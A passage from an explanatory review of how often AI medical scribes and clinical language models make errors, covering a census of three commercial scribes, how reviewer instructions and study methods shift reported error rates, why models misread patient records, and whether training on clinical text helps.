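Kernberg and colleagues also generated three notes from each transcript. Only 53% of the key facts were correct in all three, and almost 30% were correct in just one or two. If a test uses only one note per transcript, the error rate it finds therefore depends partly on chance.

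### A census of three commercial scribes

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how a study's method affects the error rate it reports. The researchers put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes of unknown make-up, called Scribes A, B and C. In 57 of the consultations, British clinicians talked to actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated US visits. The researchers wrote the remaining 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to get wrong. Scribe A wrote two notes for each consultation, which brought the total to 565 notes.

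Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then searched every note for errors 12 times. Eleven searches each covered one known type of mistake, such as a wrong dose, and the other covered anything else. The model proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each checked these candidates against the full note and transcript, under instructions to reject a candidate if they could justify doing so. Where they disagreed, another OpenAI model decided. This process upheld 618 findings.

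The 618 findings came from 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, or between 27% and 36% allowing for sampling error). Several searches often found the same error, and the researchers estimate that the findings represent about 265 distinct errors. If these were scattered at random, about 37% of notes would have at least one, so the errors cluster only moderately.

These are four of the main groups:

| Group | Findings | Consultations | Example |
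|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines | 111 | 33 | A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack. |
| Invented identity | 93 | 34 | The patient's name was inaudible, and the note used "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. |
| History written up as physical examination | 42 | 10 | On a telephone call, the clinician said that they could not examine the patient. The note has an examination section that describes a rash. |
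| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | The clinician still had to arrange a heart tracing (ECG) with reception, and the note recorded it as performed. |

Two other groups were large. Scribe A left out diagnoses that the clinician had explained to the patient (53 findings), and Scribes B and C turned words such as "yesterday" into calendar dates (44 findings). The number of consultations affected is often a better guide to how common an error is than the number of findings. For example, one small group has 11 findings about a note that recorded a splint the clinician had proposed and immediately withdrawn, but all 11 come from a single consultation and represent about two errors.

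Claude Opus 5 graded 476 of 617 findings as critical, meaning they could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. That proportion is not representative of scribe errors in general, because the earlier steps had already removed most of the minor ones.

None of the scribes received a patient record, which would normally supply the name and sex. In everyday use a scribe would also know the date of the visit. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. The rate for a scribe connected to a hospital's record system could differ from this, because access to the record might also prevent other errors, or cause new ones when the record and the conversation disagree. The adjustment also changes which product looks worst, with Scribe C falling from 42% to 30% and Scribe B from 40% to 32%.

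Scribe A had the lowest error rate, 21%, but it worked from written transcripts, while the other two worked from audio recordings. Error rates also depended on the choice of consultations. Errors appeared in 43% of notes on the British recordings, but in only 14% of notes on the ten scenarios that an author wrote without knowing about the planted details. A study that used only the British recordings would have reported a much higher overall rate for the same three products.

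### The reviewer's instructions

To measure the effect of their own method, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again, with the same notes, transcripts and settings but a different instruction. The original, strict instruction included the line "Default to REFUTED if you are uncertain". The new, lenient one asked the model to uphold a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

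| Reviewer | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error | Findings per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 2.0 |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 8.9 |

The lenient review upheld all 134 findings that the original, strict process had upheld in this sample, and 889 more. The two differed most on text under the wrong heading, such as the planned kidney test that appears under "Results" in the invented note about a cough. The strict process upheld 4% of these candidate findings, while the lenient review upheld 88%. A reviewer whose task is to reject whatever they can can easily excuse a misplaced line, even though most reviewers would want to move it.

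The reported error rate also depended on which model reviewed the notes. With the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in 55% of notes, while Claude Opus 5 found them in 28%.

No answer key shows which standard is right, but two clinicians checked small samples without knowing the models' decisions. One, a physician and co-author, agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be genuine errors. These 13 are not typical rejects, because the models had rated them as important before rejecting them. Still, the clinicians' standard seems closer to the lenient instruction than to the strict one.

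Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Doctors seem to find few errors on their own but to accept most that someone points out to them, perhaps because people tend to say yes when asked whether a flagged error is real.

Error rates also depend on how each study defines an error. Suppose the note about the cough lists "hypertension". Nobody used the word, but the inference is reasonable because the doctor switched the patient from one blood pressure tablet to another. Another vendor's team, also cited by Fox and colleagues, reduced the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by treating reasonable clinical inferences as supported. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on the risks of scribes, points out that some studies count only factual inaccuracies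 as hallucinations, while others include omissions.

### Weaknesses of the census

The consultations involved actors or invented patients, and real visits are often longer and messier. Clinicians formally checked only 33 of the 618 findings. Claude Opus 5 both proposed the candidates and helped to judge them, but it does not seem to have favoured its own proposals, since it was the harsher of the two judges. The researchers ran the review process only once, so they do not know how much a second run would differ. Nobody checked the 7,780 candidates that Claude Opus 5 dismissed as unimportant at the start, and the number of errors it missed entirely is unknown.

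The census also has no notes written by clinicians, so it can't show whether the scribes did better or worse than the doctors they assist. Reviewers find errors in doctors' notes too, as the comparison by Palm and colleagues showed.

The researchers did the study at Composo, which builds commercial tools for evaluating AI, so they stand to gain if hospitals worry about errors and pay for testing. They used none of Composo's commercial products in the study and have published their prompts, model versions and findings, so others can repeat the method. They have not named the scribes or released the notes, so outsiders cannot check the figures for a particular product.

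These weaknesses make 31.3% an unreliable estimate of how often scribes err in practice. They affect the experiment with the instructions much less, because it compares two reviews of the same candidates.

### Disagreement about omissions

Most audits of scribes have found that omissions are the most common error, but the share of errors that are omissions varies between audits. It is far lower in the census than in the others.

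| Study | System | How reviewers found errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, prompts alone | Experts' list of key facts | 86% |
| Biro and colleagues, product A | Product of unknown make-up | Residents who had just read the doctor's part aloud checked the draft | 83% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Five products of unknown make-up | Experts' list of key facts | 76% |
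| Biro and colleagues, product B | Product of unknown make-up | Same as for product A | 54% |
| Fox and colleagues | Three products of unknown make-up | Language models compared the note with the transcript | 23% |

Some of this variation reflects real differences between products. Biro and colleagues tested two products with the same scripts and procedure, and found that omissions made up 83% of product A's errors and 54% of product B's. Product B put more text where it did not belong. The samples were small, with 66 errors for product A and 61 for product B, but chance would not easily produce such a large difference in error types.

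The census's low figure has more to do with its method. The strict review upheld 24.6% of candidate fabrications but only 6.1% of candidate omissions. A reviewer can search the transcript to settle whether a fact in the note was invented, but has to judge whether an omitted fact belonged there. A reviewer told to reject anything arguable will therefore reject a much larger share of omissions than of fabrications.

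The models also rejected an omission if the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A model that re-examined 40 rejected omissions attributed ten of the rejections to this rule. If the note about the cough mentioned the penicillin allergy in the plan but left the allergy section blank, the census would not count an omission, even though a doctor who later looked only at the allergy section would miss the allergy.

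Strict review cannot be the whole explanation, however. In the sample of 115 notes, omissions made up only 31% of the candidate errors before review, so accepting every candidate would still have given a figure well below the 54% to 86% in the other audits. How each study searched for errors probably matters more. Anderson and colleagues and Kernberg and colleagues started from a list of facts that a good note should contain, and counted each missing fact as an error. No one can make a similar list of everything a model might invent. In the 115-note sample, Claude Opus 5 had to identify missing facts without a list, which language models do badly, according to a companion paper by the same team. The 23% figure is therefore not good evidence that newer scribes omit less.

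A scribe's inputs also affect which types of error it makes. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used both video and sound to record simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, and only ten of those errors were omissions. Omissions were far more common with sound alone.

The census does agree with one earlier study when both rates are calculated per note. It found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, and physicians in the pilot by Taylor and colleagues reported omissions in 18%. The agreement may be a coincidence. The physicians had a low threshold, since the survey asked whether the draft left out anything they would have included, but they relied on memory. The census used a more thorough search and a higher threshold. These two differences push the rate in opposite directions and could roughly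 cancel out.

### Scales for the quality of a whole note

Some researchers rate the note as a whole instead of counting errors. The most common scale is the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9. Raters score a note from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and brevity, for a total between 9 and 45. The comparison of 11 scribes with clinicians in the US veterans' health system used a modified version.

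A scale like this is useful only if different raters give the same note similar scores. In *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful*, Walker, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested this on 220 notes from an Australian emergency department, half of them written with the help of human scribes. Two staff members rated each note. The correlation between their scores was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. One note received 18 points from one rater and 41 from the other. The raters included nurses as well as doctors, had no training in the scale and spent only a few minutes on each note, so trained raters might agree more closely.

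Palm and colleagues reported high agreement on a modified PDQI-9, but they used a different statistic, called r_WG. It compares the variance of the raters' scores for a note (s²) with the variance that random scoring would produce (σ²):

r_WG = 1 − s² / σ²

On a five-point scale, σ² is 2. Suppose one reviewer gives note X a 4 and note Y a 5, and another gives X a 5 and Y a 4. The variance for each note is 0.5, so r_WG is 0.75, which Palm and colleagues would class as high agreement, but the reviewers disagree about which note is better, and the correlation between their scores is −1. When nearly all scores are 4 or 5, r_WG can be high even if the scale cannot separate good notes from slightly worse ones.

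Suki, which makes the scribe in that study, has since published a view of the scale that seems much less favourable. *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* (Gupta) describes a test by Suki on 84 pairs of notes, in which raters could not agree on what counted as a hallucination and even their accuracy scores were unreliable. The page advertises a white paper and gives few details.

Researchers have also developed a scale for rating AI summaries. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), agreement among five evaluators was 0.867 by the intraclass correlation coefficient and 0.575 by Krippendorff's alpha, two standard measures that equal 1 when agreement is perfect. Most readers would call the first figure good and the second mediocre, so a claim that a scale is "reliable" is hard to interpret unless it names the statistic.

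Even consistent scores can hide errors, because a note with a wrong dose can still be clear, well organised and pleasant to read. The notes that Anderson and colleagues tested averaged 36 out of 45 on the PDQI-9, but about a quarter of their key facts were missing or wrong. Earlier research, cited by Kernberg and colleagues, associated a score of 36.6 with notes that readers considered good or excellent. The scribe with the fewest errors (16.7% of key facts) scored 35.0, while one with more errors (22.1%) had the highest score, 39.4. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six products left things out, but the evaluators rated every product's notes good or excellent.

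### Questions about a quoted error rate

A hospital that hears that a scribe has "a 2% error rate" should ask the supplier:

- **What is it 2% of?** Sentences, key facts and notes give very different figures. The hospital should ask for the share of notes with at least one error, and the share with a serious one.
- **Who looked for the errors, and what were their instructions?** The hospital should ask to see the instructions, including any threshold for severity. Fox and colleagues mention a vendor that advertised a 90.2% rate for capturing information but counted a missing item only if it was major or critical.
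- **Did the reviewers search for omissions?** A check that only compares the note's statements with the transcript cannot find them.
- **Which consultations, and which version of the product?** The hospital should also ask whether the scribe had access to the patient's record during the test.
- **How did clinicians' notes score under the same method?** Without this figure, a high rate may only mean that the reviewers were strict.
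- **How many notes did the reviewers check?** With 115 notes, the range around the census's rate of 27.8% runs from about 21% to 37%. A sample of that size can't separate two products whose true rates differ by ten points.
- **Can the supplier repeat the test on the hospital's own consultations?** The model fees for finding and reviewing errors in the census came to about $530 for all 565 notes. A hospital would also need time to play recordings to the scribe, and approval to send transcripts and notes to the companies that run the reviewing models.

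## What makes a model misread a record?

Models often misread records for reasons other than missing medical knowledge. When a model reviewed the medicines of British patients, only 14% of its failures were factual mistakes. More often, it applied the relevant rule without accounting for the patient's situation. Other errors come from the record itself, or from the software that chooses which parts the model receives.

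Researchers can't directly observe a model misreading a sentence, so they mostly infer the cause from the output. Experiments that change only one thing, such as the amount of text, give stronger evidence. The six causes below overlap, and a single error can have more than one.

### The record contradicts itself

Clinicians usually write a note by editing a copy of an earlier one or filling in a template. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) found that 50.1% of the words in 104 million notes duplicated earlier documentation. In *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of 23,630 hospital progress notes in which clinicians had written only 18% of the text themselves. *CARE* (2026) counted only near-identical sentences within one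 hospital stay and still found them in 484 of 500 admissions.

Copied text causes errors when it is no longer true of the patient. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* gives symptoms and physical examination findings as examples of text that goes out of date. In the invented case of the woman with a cough, later notes might still include "takes ramipril", copied from an old list, after her doctor has replaced it with losartan. A model summarising her medicines would then find both drugs, and the wrong one might appear more often.

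Records also contain contradictions because staff have to enter the same fact in several places. A nurse interviewed for *Optimizing clinical documentation in virtual hospitals* described entering a phone call in the record, telling a manager about it, and then remembering that it also had to go into a spreadsheet. *Data Quality–Driven Improvement in Health Care* mentions patients whose records contained codes for both type 1 and type 2 diabetes.

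Repeated text in a record seems fairly harmless on its own. Cahoon and colleagues built software that removes copied and templated text, and it shortened the notes of 1,000 randomly chosen patients by 47%. When they used it on the notes of liver transplant and obstetric patients, models extracted facts about as accurately as before, with average F1 scores changing by less than 0.01. Contradictions are probably more harmful. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) found that models answered less accurately when their sources conflicted, although those sources were abstracts of medical research, not patient records.

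AI-written text in a record can also mislead models that read it later. For *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) took 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, which predates language models, and inserted AI-written summaries of the earlier notes. They then had other models write the hospital course from the altered records. When AI summaries made up half of the record, a language model rated the accuracy of the results about half a point lower, on a five-point scale, than when copied human text took up the same space. Having a model reword the copied notes made no difference, so the problem seems to be the content of AI summaries rather than their wording. The effect was modest, about half as large as the normal variation between two runs of the same model.

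In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues added a diagnosis to an existing note as an unconfirmed possibility. The main model included it in its summary in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often occurs alongside the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. The summaries almost always still called it a possibility, but even a possible diagnosis can affect care. A clinician reviewed a sample and found seven diagnoses that had carried over into the summary despite having no support in the original record. Five seemed likely to cause unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

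### The status of a fact is lost

"Breast cancer" in a list of the patient's diagnoses refers to the patient's own illness, but after the words "mother had" it refers to family history. A test can be planned, done or cancelled, and a symptom can be present or denied. These distinctions often depend on one small word or on the heading above the text, so they are easy to lose in a summary. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) points out that structured tables typically cover the current hospital stay, whereas notes may also include past history and future plans. The software it describes labels each item in a note as past, active or planned before comparing it with the tables.

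AI scribes make the same kind of mistake with conversations. Besides the planned heart tracing recorded as done, Fox and colleagues found a note that recorded a grandmother's cancer as the mother's. Another listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the clinician had offered a choice between them. A third recorded advice about the risks of aspirin as given that day, when the clinician had asked whether a previous doctor had discussed them. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) includes user complaints that scribes confuse what the patient said with what a caregiver said.

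Timing is especially difficult for language models. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), software built on these models turned mental health notes into timelines. Human reviewers found 608 timing errors, which affected 50 of the 52 notes. In 151 cases, the timeline gave a date during the hospital stay for a medicine the patient was already taking before admission, so a reader could conclude that the hospital had started the drug.

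### The model fills a gap

If a fact is missing from a record, the output should indicate that. A model may instead supply a likely answer, such as "lungs clear" in the invented note about the cough. Fox and colleagues found made-up dates, including one case where "last December" became December 2025, although the patient's stated age ruled that year out.

In *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) measured how often models answer questions when the patient's history does not contain the answer. They used a model to turn the records of 385 patients into dialogues between patient and clinician, and wrote 1,500 questions that the dialogues could not answer. Four models answered between 9% and 30% of these questions anyway when given a patient's whole history, and between 1% and 12% when given only the last visit. Perhaps a longer history contains more details that look like an answer,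 such as a result from the wrong date.

Giving the model less text is not a good solution, because models that saw only the last visit gave the right laboratory value at most 16% of the time, compared with about 80% with the full history. The dialogues are tidier than real notes, so the rates in a hospital could be quite different.

### The relevant passage is missing or overlooked

*ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when they have to find the relevant facts in a record themselves. It has 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in the care of 976 pregnant patients at one hospital. Each of 17 models answered every question under three conditions: with only the relevant facts, with the records from the day of the decision, and with the patient's full history up to that day.

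Every model was less accurate with the full history than with only the relevant facts, by 8 to 23 percentage points. The most accurate, Gemini 3 Flash, fell from 79.1% to 68.7%. Accuracy was lower for longer histories, and lowest on questions that required combining facts from different visits. Still, most models did even worse with only that day's records, so the older notes did help them. A model that got one question about a patient wrong was usually more likely to get a later question about the same patient wrong, which suggests that some records are much harder to read than others. Most of the 17 models were small or fast, and the largest models might lose less accuracy.

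The effect of length also depends on the model. In the Finnish study of breast cancer records, Saukkoriipi and colleagues found that the best model's accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.4% on the shortest quarter of records to 93.8% on the longest. The weakest model's accuracy fell from 61.3% to 40.6%. The accuracy of one model specialised in Finnish fell from 92.6% to 6.2% because the longest records did not fit into its context window. The longer records belonged to different patients from the shorter ones, so length may not be the only reason accuracy fell.

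Some systems shorten the history before the model sees it, which can remove the links between facts. A summary might keep "anaemia" and "kidney disease" but drop the doctor's opinion that one caused the other. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences in which a physician attributed a finding to a diagnosis, then used software to compress each history into a summary or a set of stored facts. Models that worked from the compressed versions recovered at most 5.3% of the inserted links.

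A larger experiment suggests that giving a model the right text matters more than giving it a lot of text. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology. It classed a wrong answer as a high-risk error if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement.

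| What the model received with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| Evidence written by clinicians | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| The same evidence and one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% |
| Text from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% |

These were exam-style questions, not patient records, and the searches covered a radiology reference website. The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the evidence, so 2.6% is a best case that an ordinary search is unlikely to reach. In the table, a search or a long input helped little by comparison, and a single distracting sentence raised the high-risk rate by about a third.

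The models' confidence was of little use as a warning of errors. Wind and colleagues measured it by how consistently a model chose the same option when asked repeatedly. When the models had no evidence to draw on, their confidence averaged 95% for correct answers and 88% for high-risk errors.

### The model knows the rule but not the patient

Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, tested whether a model could review patients' medicines. They selected 300 patients from the records of about 2.1 million adults in north-west England, then excluded those with poor data, leaving 277. They deliberately included many patients with complex needs or risky prescriptions. The model was gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and they steered it with prompts alone. It had to list any problems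 with each patient's medicines and propose what to do. An experienced clinician then judged its answers.

The model was very good at detecting that something was wrong. It flagged all 206 patients who, according to the clinician, needed a change, and correctly cleared 59 of the other 71. It was much worse at identifying the specific problems and proposing what to do about them. It identified exactly the right problems in 121 of the 206 patients, and proposed a fully appropriate response for only 71 of those 121. Overall, its output was completely correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%).

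The researchers sorted 178 failures into five patterns:

| Pattern | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on uncertain information | 51 | A woman on the contraceptive pill had a pregnancy recorded five months earlier. The model recommended stopping the pill at once, without checking whether she was still pregnant. |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | A frail woman of 80 had come off her heart medicines nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting every one. |
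| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | A patient took ramipril tablets of 2.5 and 1.25 milligrams to reach a dose of 3.75. The model treated the second prescription as a mistake. |
| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | The model misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, in three cases, once as an opioid. |
| Choosing an unsafe way to reach the right goal | 23 | The model recommended stopping amitriptyline immediately instead of reducing the dose gradually. |

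Better instructions might not prevent these misreadings. The researchers had already explained in the prompt that duplicate prescriptions are often deliberate, and had told the model to consider whether a patient was receiving palliative care. They also required it to recommend specific actions, such as "Stop diltiazem" instead of "Review cardiac medications", and they think this requirement may have made it overconfident.

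Some of the failures may be due more to missing information than to the model. The records contained codes but no free text, so a frail patient's wish to take fewer tablets would probably not have appeared. A model with access to the notes might have done better. Missing information is less likely to explain the ramipril error, because the two doses were in the record.

A clinician judged that 48% of the failures would cause no harm if someone followed the advice without checking it, and another 44% would cause only mild harm. One failure could have caused severe harm because the model recommended immediately stopping verapamil in a patient who was probably taking it to control an irregular heartbeat. The accuracy figures may be too high because a single clinician judged all 277 patients while looking at the model's answers.

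More recent models, working from full clinical notes, have a similar problem. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat behind the nose. At each stage of care, the models received only the information available at that time. A language model marked their answers against a checklist written for each patient. The marking model agreed with human experts on 80% of items, while the experts agreed with each other on 84%.

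The table shows how often the models omitted a required decision or got it wrong, averaged over all 30.

| Stage of care | Omitted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging (how far the cancer has spread) | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Side effects | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | 30.4% | 1.0% |

The averages include some weak models. Across all the stages, counting both the use of evidence and decisions, the weakest model omitted 42.5% of the required items. GPT-5.1 omitted 5.2% and got 3.7% wrong, Gemini 3.1 omitted 11.7% and got 4.1% wrong, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 omitted 7.1% and got 7.4% wrong.

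Even the strong models had trouble with staging. GPT-5.1 got 29.4% of staging decisions wrong, although it scored 90 out of 100 for finding and using the relevant evidence in this task. So it had usually found the right scan results but drew the wrong conclusion from them. The models typically erred by counting unremarkable lymph nodes as cancerous or by combining correct findings into the wrong overall stage. These errors matter because the stage helps determine how intensive the treatment should be. When the models left something out, it was often a preparatory step, such as screening for hepatitis B or checking the patient's hearing and teeth before treatment.

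### Different wording or another run changes the answer

Saukkoriipi and colleagues asked each question in two ways that meant the same thing. The best model's two answers agreed 97.3% of the time. In 16 of the 1,664 pairs (0.96%), however, one wording produced the correct answer and the other a clinically significant error. The researchers had set the models to give the same output for the same input, so the wording alone caused these differences. A doctor who asks only once can't tell which kind of wording they used.

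The level of detail in a request has a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues compared their standard request with a broad one and with a detailed checklist, using the same records and scoring. The broad request lowered the average quality of decisions for all 30 models, typically by about ten points out of 100. In one case, the answer no longer mentioned a biopsy, a search for distant spread or routine blood tests. The answers weren't necessarily wrong, since the scoring required details that the broad request had not asked for, but busy clinicians do tend to ask short questions.

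The checklist improved decisions by about two points but made 28 of the 30 models less faithful to the record. When a request names an item, a model may supply it even if the record doesn't mention it. One answer about side effects, written with the checklist, usefully graded the inflammation in the patient's mouth but also stated that the patient had an inflamed oesophagus, which nobody had confirmed.

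The same request can produce different answers because the software often picks each token partly at random. Normand and colleagues ran their medication review ten times per patient and scored each result from 0 to 1. On average, a patient's best and worst scores differed by 0.55. The model repeated its initial decision in 96% of reruns for patients it had flagged, but in only 63% for patients it had cleared.

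Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer does not help much. Wind and colleagues tried this with eight models, most of which answered each radiology question 20 times, and average accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. Voting can correct occasional errors, but not those a model makes nearly every time.

### Patient groups, languages and specialties

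Models are more likely to make errors with complex patients. In the NHS study, the model's average score fell from 0.83 for patients on four medicines or fewer to 0.65 for those on 15 or more. The model also scored lower on older patients, but they tend to take more medicines and have more illnesses, and the researchers could not separate these effects.

Normand and colleagues also tested whether a patient's stated ethnicity changed the model's advice. They made three copies of each record, differing only in a line that described the patient as White, Asian or Black. The average scores were almost identical (0.472, 0.474 and 0.471), which is good evidence that the label did not affect this model's accuracy on this task. The test could not show whether the model does worse for groups whose records are less complete or less accurate, because each patient's three copies contained the same history.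 That would require comparing real patients from different groups.

The evidence on language is also incomplete. The Finnish study shows that general-purpose models can answer questions accurately from records written mostly in Finnish, but it had no matching English records, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost by working in a smaller language. Accents also matter for scribes. The comparison of 11 scribes in the US veterans' health system included accented speech, but the recorded visits also differed in medical content, so the effect of accent is hard to isolate.

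These studies also can't be used to rank specialties by how often models make errors, because they cover breast cancer, pregnancy, one throat cancer and general practice prescribing, each with its own questions and scoring. Error rates can also vary widely within a specialty. The same 30 models got 48% of staging decisions wrong but only 3% of treatment decisions for patients with the same cancer.

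## Does training on clinical text solve the problem?

Training on clinical text, together with labelled examples of the task, clearly helps a model predict what will happen to a patient. The evidence that it makes a model's notes and summaries more faithful to the record is much weaker. Radiologists in Berlin checked summaries from four models fine-tuned to write them and found hallucinations in 23% to 25%.

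Everything a summary should contain is already in the record, but a prediction concerns something that hasn't happened yet, and the record may contain few of its causes. For example, whether an insurer will refuse a claim depends partly on the insurer's rules and the hospital's billing habits. A model can learn such patterns from the known outcomes of past cases, which researchers call labels.

### The case for clinical training

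The best evidence for clinical training comes from New York University (NYU). Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, built a family of models called Lang1 from scratch. They pretrained the models on 80 billion tokens from the university's health system and 627 billion tokens of internet text. The clinical part came from about 180 million notes on 11.7 million patients, written between 2003 and 2023. They then fine-tuned the models on past cases to predict five things:

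- whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge
- whether the patient will die during the stay
- how long the stay will last, in four bands
- how much long-term illness the patient has, in five bands of a standard score
- whether the insurer will deny the claim.

They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick at random one patient who had the outcome and one who did not. AUROC is the probability that the model gave the first patient the higher risk score (s₁) and the second the lower one (s₀), with ties counting as half:

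AUROC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

Suppose a model gives scores of 0.7 and 0.3 to two patients who returned to hospital, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three who did not. There are six ways to pair a patient who returned with one who did not. The model gives the returning patient the higher score in five of them, so its AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50% on average.

Without fine-tuning, both general-purpose and medical models scored between 36.6% and 71.7% on four of the five tasks. Deaths in hospital were the exception, where the best of them reached 94.2%. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues give these averages across the five tasks, all on notes from 2024, after the training data ended:

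| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuned on the tasks? | Average AUROC | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | 1 billion | Yes | 85.2% | 76.7–95.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 70 billion | Yes | 80.5% | 70.4–91.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | No | 72.5% | 60.4–94.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | Yes | 72.4% | 64.4–78.8% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | No | 59.5% | 49.4–69.8% |

Lang1-1B and Llama 3.2 1B are the same size and had the same labels, so the 13-point gap between them suggests that pretraining on clinical notes helps small models a great deal. But before fine-tuning on labelled examples, Lang1 predicted these outcomes no better than chance, however much clinical text it had been trained on, although its reading comprehension improved steadily with more text. The main benefit of the clinical text was that the model needed fewer labels. With only 100 labelled examples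 of readmission, Lang1-1B scored 17.9 points higher than a model of the same size further trained on published biomedical text.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that death may be the exception because medical literature describes the signs of a dying patient at length. By contrast, little is published about which claims a particular insurer rejects.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o. The researchers could not see its probabilities, so they asked it each question ten times and counted the answers, which produces many ties and probably lowers its AUROC. They also fine-tuned every model on at most the first 512 tokens of each note, a few hundred words. The untuned models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones might do better. Still, other studies had similar results. In *GLoC-EHR* (2026), prompted models did far worse than every trained model at predicting death, long stays and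 readmission, and asking them to reason step by step made the ranking worse. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) found that prompted frontier models estimated survival times realistically but generally did worse than methods built for the task.

*Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding* (Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues, 2025) tested the web versions of five general-purpose models by pasting in parts of 300 discharge summaries and asking for the main diagnosis, its billing code and the patient's risk of readmission. Software that compares meanings judged the diagnosis close enough in 79% to 90% of cases, but the code was right in only 14.6% to 45.3%. So the models often named the right disease but gave the wrong code for it. A lookup table might fix many of these errors without any training on clinical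 text.

The readmission results ranged from 33% to 72.6% correct, but they are hard to interpret. The researchers counted each patient's admissions in the whole database and split the counts into low, medium and high, rather than recording whether patients came back within 30 days. Half of the patients had only one admission, so calling everybody "low" would have scored 50%, and three of the five models scored less than that. The other two, which reason before they answer, scored above 70%. Their F1 scores were hardly better than that of Llama 3.1, which was right for 41% of patients, so it is hard to see how both measures can be correct.

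### Good rankings, wrong probabilities

A model can rank patients well and still be badly wrong about each patient's risk. If all its risk estimates are doubled, its AUROC does not change because the ranking is the same, but a doctor who treats everyone with an estimated risk above 20% will treat far too many people.

*Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), argues that risk estimates from generative models trained on millions of health records need to be checked against real outcomes. These models simulate possible futures for a patient as sequences of diagnoses, tests and medicines. If 60 of 100 simulated futures include a readmission, the model reports a 60% risk. That percentage describes the simulations and may differ from the rate among real patients. The article recommends checking calibration, which means that about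 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% should have the outcome. It also recommends reporting results for rare events separately, testing on very different patients, and counting the futures that the model fails to complete. Developers should also check for shortcuts, such as relying on an administrative discharge code instead of the illness.

These models are not chatbots that lack medical data. They have already had extensive clinical training, and the warning applies to them anyway.

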